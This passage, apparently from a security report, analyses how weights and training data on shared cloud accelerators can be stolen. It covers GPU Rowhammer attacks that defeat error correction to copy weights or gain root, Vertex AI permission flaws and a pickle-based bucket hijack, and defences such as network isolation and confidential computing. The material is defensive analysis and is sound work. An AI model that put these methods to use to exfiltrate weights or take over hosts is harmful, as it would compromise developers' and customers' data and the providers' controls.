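The researchers tested this on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, while it was also running a language model for another user. The attack copied about 16 GB of weights in about a minute and a half. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from four open-weight families, and simple statistics on the stolen weights were enough to tell the families apart. This is the clearest demonstration so far that one user of an accelerator can steal another's weights, although the researchers acted as both users.

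The victim was serving the model, but a training job would probably be just as easy to read. Training changes the weights while the attacker copies them, so the copy would mix values from different steps. This mixing might matter little, because few of the 16-bit values changed at each step in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, and an adapter job does not change the base weights at all.

The attack required error correction to be off. After the 2025 attack, Nvidia had advised customers to turn it on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. But error correction uses about 6% of the memory on these cards and slows them by up to 10%, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that left it off by default.

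### Defeating error correction

Error correction on the A6000 appears to add 8 check bits to every 128 bits of data, which lets it repair one wrong bit and detect two, but three can pass unnoticed. The earlier attacks changed too few bits to exploit this. GPUHammer, for example, changed about 16 per gigabyte of memory.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised that to between 72,000 and 377,000 on four workstation cards by concentrating more of the memory accesses on the rows next to the target. With error correction on, they tested four sections of an A6000's memory and caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it did not detect.

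The team used both kinds of error to become root on the host. Finding suitable memory locations took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. The undetected error worked even with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory an accelerator can reach. A detected error makes the accelerator shut down after about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough for the attack if the IOMMU was off.

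The demonstration used an ordinary program on a single-tenant machine. On a reassigned node, an attacker who became root in this way could leave a hidden program behind for the next customer, so the provider would have to reinstall the node's software between customers as well as clear its memory. On a node divided between customers, root would give the attacker immediate access to the neighbours' data.

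An attacker can also crash the card. On the A6000, detected errors occurred about once an hour, and recovery in a cloud can take 20 minutes each time. Frequent crashes would also make a long training job save its weights more often. If a save takes one minute, the best interval under the formula given earlier is 11 minutes for one failure an hour, compared with about 170 minutes for one failure every ten days, so the job would write its weights to storage about 15 times as often.

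The most valuable weights are probably safe from this attack for now. Lin and colleagues caused no errors on the cards they tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type used in the data-centre accelerators that run large training jobs. An A6000 has 48 GB of memory, enough to fine-tune an adapter for a small open-weight model, so the secrets most at risk on such cards are customers' adapters and training examples. Some of those customers could not protect themselves, because the researchers' cloud provider did not let customers turn on error correction for three of the four card types.

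There is no complete software fix. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that Nvidia issued guidance on 21 August 2026 and that the researchers will publish the attack code on 15 November. OSG (2026), a network of shared computing sites for research, passes on Nvidia's advice to turn on both error correction and the IOMMU, watch for unusual numbers of memory errors, review how customers share accelerators, and use data-centre products where security matters most. Lin and colleagues warn that the count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, so a provider that relies on it could miss a long attack. They recommend memory chips that count how often a program activates each row.

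### Who can run code beside a fine-tuning job

These attacks all require the attacker to run their own code on the target's machine. Ordinary customers of the fine-tuning services described earlier supply only data, settings or requests, and do not appear to have that ability.

An attacker would therefore need another way in, such as a flaw in how the training software handles an uploaded file. They could also rent a container and run their own code in it, if the provider puts rented containers on the same nodes as fine-tuning jobs. Microsoft does not disclose what else runs on the idle machines of its Developer tier, so such sharing is possible there but unconfirmed.

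The fourth premise is stronger for companies that rent out shared accelerators by the container. Their customers mostly train open-weight models there, so a successful attack would expose the customers' data and fine-tuned models but no closed base weights.

### Weak separation in cloud permissions

An attacker who exploits cloud permissions does not need to share a machine with the target. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has found several permission weaknesses in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models.

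Google runs customers' tuning jobs in separate cloud projects that it manages. Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, describes two flaws in this arrangement. In one, a custom training job ran under an identity that could read all the storage in the customer's own project, so someone with permission only to start a training job could read all of it.

The other flaw let a malicious model, once deployed, read the customer's other deployed models. A customer might download such a model from a public site without knowing what it contained. Unit 42 used this flaw to copy fine-tuned adapters, which Google's interface did not let customers export. All the models belonged to the researchers' own test project, and the copied files did not include the base weights of Google's language models. Google has fixed both flaws.

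*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes an attack that could start from an unrelated customer's account. When a customer uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, Google's software used one with a predictable name and did not check who owned it. An attacker could create a bucket with that name in advance, and the victim's software would then upload the model to it, giving the attacker the customer's weights without any further step.

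Hadad also showed that the attacker could replace the uploaded file with one containing hidden code. The file was in the pickle format, so the code ran when the victim deployed the model. The code could then obtain credentials for the Google-managed project that hosted the victim's deployments. In Hadad's test environment, those credentials gave access to the files of other deployed models, including one complete model with its trained weights.

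The attack worked with two versions of Google's software, and only if the default bucket didn't already exist in that region. Hadad reported it on 5 March 2026. By 15 April Google had added a random part to the bucket's name and started checking who owned the bucket.

These flaws can defeat every way of assigning nodes because the attacker targets the files and doesn't need to reach the accelerators. Even a customer with reserved machines could have uploaded a model to the wrong bucket. The main remedy is to give each job an identity that can open only its own files. Unit 42 also reported in 2026 that an attacker could turn an AI agent on Vertex AI against a customer's whole cloud environment. Google responded by clarifying in its documentation how the platform uses accounts and permissions.

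| Attack | What the researchers reached | Test conditions | Arrangement most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIAScape, Wiz | Root on the host | Test host | Nodes divided by containers |
| LeftoverLocals, Trail of Bits | Chatbot replies | Cards from four other makers, not Nvidia | Customers on one accelerator |
| GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues | Weights of open models, and root on the host | A6000, error correction off | Customers on one accelerator |
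| GPUThor, Lin and colleagues | Root on the host | A6000, error correction on | Divided nodes, and reassigned nodes if not reinstalled |
| ModeLeak, Unit 42 | Adapters and other deployed models | Researchers' own cloud project | All |
| Pickle in the Middle, Hadad | Deployed models, one with full weights | Researcher's own test environment | All |

None of these tests extracted a developer's closed base weights, or gradients or optimizer moments from a training job. Root access to a training host would normally be enough to extract the gradients and optimizer moments, however.

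### Cutting the training program off from the network

A training program must read the weights, but it does not need to be able to send them anywhere. Amazon's SageMaker platform has a setting called network isolation that stops the program from sending them. *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026), from AWS's draft guide for its European cloud, describes this setting.

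By default, training containers on SageMaker can connect to the internet. AWS warns that malicious code in a public software library could use this connection to send out the customer's data. With network isolation turned on, the container can't make outside calls, even to Amazon's storage. It also receives no cloud credentials, so an intruder can't steal them the way Unit 42 did in Google's custom jobs. SageMaker fetches the training data and uploads the results separately, using permissions that the container can't access. If a job uses several machines, its containers can communicate only with each other.

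AWS requires network isolation for software and models that customers buy through its marketplace, where one company's code runs on another's data. Customers cannot use network isolation with two of Amazon's ready-made containers, including one for reinforcement learning, because these need direct access to storage.

An attacker who controlled the training program could still get the base weights out by writing them to the results folder, which SageMaker would upload. For an adapter job, a provider could block this by checking file sizes. A rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 87 MB, while even a 4-bit copy of the base model takes 4 GB, about 46 times as much. In a full-parameter job, the expected result is a complete model, so a size check would not help.

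Network isolation protects the developer only if the customer cannot open the job's output files. An ordinary SageMaker job saves them to storage that the customer controls, which is safe for open weights. For closed weights, the provider has to keep the files itself, as Amazon does with Nova checkpoints on HyperPod. An attacker who escaped from the container to the host might also get around the isolation, depending on where SageMaker keeps the credentials it uses to transfer files.

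### Encryption while the job runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but the host has to decrypt them to use them, and an attacker with root can then read them. Confidential computing hides the weights from the host's operating system even while the job runs.

On Nvidia's data-centre accelerators, confidential computing also requires support from the server's processor. The processor runs the job inside a protected virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with a key the host's operating system cannot obtain. The accelerator blocks outside access to its memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the virtual machine. In the Hopper generation, the weights are stored unencrypted in the accelerator's memory, which is in the same package as the chip.

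With confidential computing, an intruder who escaped from a neighbouring container to the host would find only encrypted data. This helps a developer who distrusts the cloud company or other tenants. But the training program inside the virtual machine can still read the weights, so confidential computing does little against a customer who can run code in that program.

Confidential computing may not stop Rowhammer either. Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether GPUBreach would work with confidential computing enabled. They also cite research showing that information about the messages between processor and accelerator can leak even with this protection on.

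Before sending the decryption key, the owner of the weights needs proof that the protection is active. In a process called attestation, the accelerator measures its firmware and hardware configuration and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The owner releases the decryption key only if the measurements match the expected values.

Harmless changes can also make attestation fail. To avoid replacing some Hopper accelerators, Nvidia permanently switches off their faulty memory channels, and this changes the accelerators' measurements. With certain versions of Nvidia's driver, the change could make a secure accelerator fail attestation. Such failures matter more in training, because every accelerator in a job must pass. If one in 1,000 wrongly failed (an invented figure), about 3% of jobs on 32 accelerators would have at least one failure.

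Training is also harder to protect because accelerators exchange so much data. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one accelerator for serving, so only text passes in and out. Full-parameter training needs several accelerators, which exchange gradients at every step and, under third-stage sharding, weights as well. The table gives the amounts for eight accelerators. It assumes two invented speeds for encrypted traffic, 4 GB a second if the data must pass through the server's processor and 400 GB a second if the hardware encrypts direct links between accelerators.

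| Training job, 8 billion parameters | Data each accelerator receives per step | Time at 4 GB/s | Time at 400 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter, third-stage sharding | 42 GB | 10.5 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Rank-16 adapter, base weights sharded | 28 GB | 7 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Rank-16 adapter, full base model on each accelerator | 0.15 GB | 0.04 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |

Adapters greatly reduce the overhead of confidential training if each accelerator can hold the whole base model. If the provider shards the frozen weights across accelerators, most of the traffic between them remains. The gap in overhead between training and serving is also smaller for models that need several accelerators to answer a request, because those accelerators exchange activations for every token.

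Nvidia designed its Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper, to use hardware encryption on the direct links between accelerators. This should remove most of the encryption overhead inside a node. A job on several nodes must still encrypt its traffic over the cluster network.

Confidential computing is weaker against someone with physical access to the server. In the TEE.fail attack (2025), researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. On Intel processors, they recovered attestation keys. On AMD processors, they recovered signing keys that software was using inside the protected virtual machine, but not the processor's own attestation key. With an Intel attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass the attestation check, and the owner of the weights would then send that machine the key to decrypt them.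 A customer who rents machines over the internet could not do this, but a data-centre employee might.

### What codes and company standards require

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes security commitments for the most capable models. These apply to unreleased weights wherever a company stores them, so they cover copies on fine-tuning hosts, although the code has no separate rules for such hosts. Signatories are expected to keep a register of the devices and locations that hold the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and use confidential computing where appropriate.

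But the code exempts any model that is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption probably applies to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Microsoft's customers can fine-tune, because newer open-weight models are likely to be more capable. Anthropic's policy similarly does not require ASL-3 protections for Claude Haiku 4.5. RAND's level 3 is stricter about machines because it bans shared devices, but no provider has to follow it.
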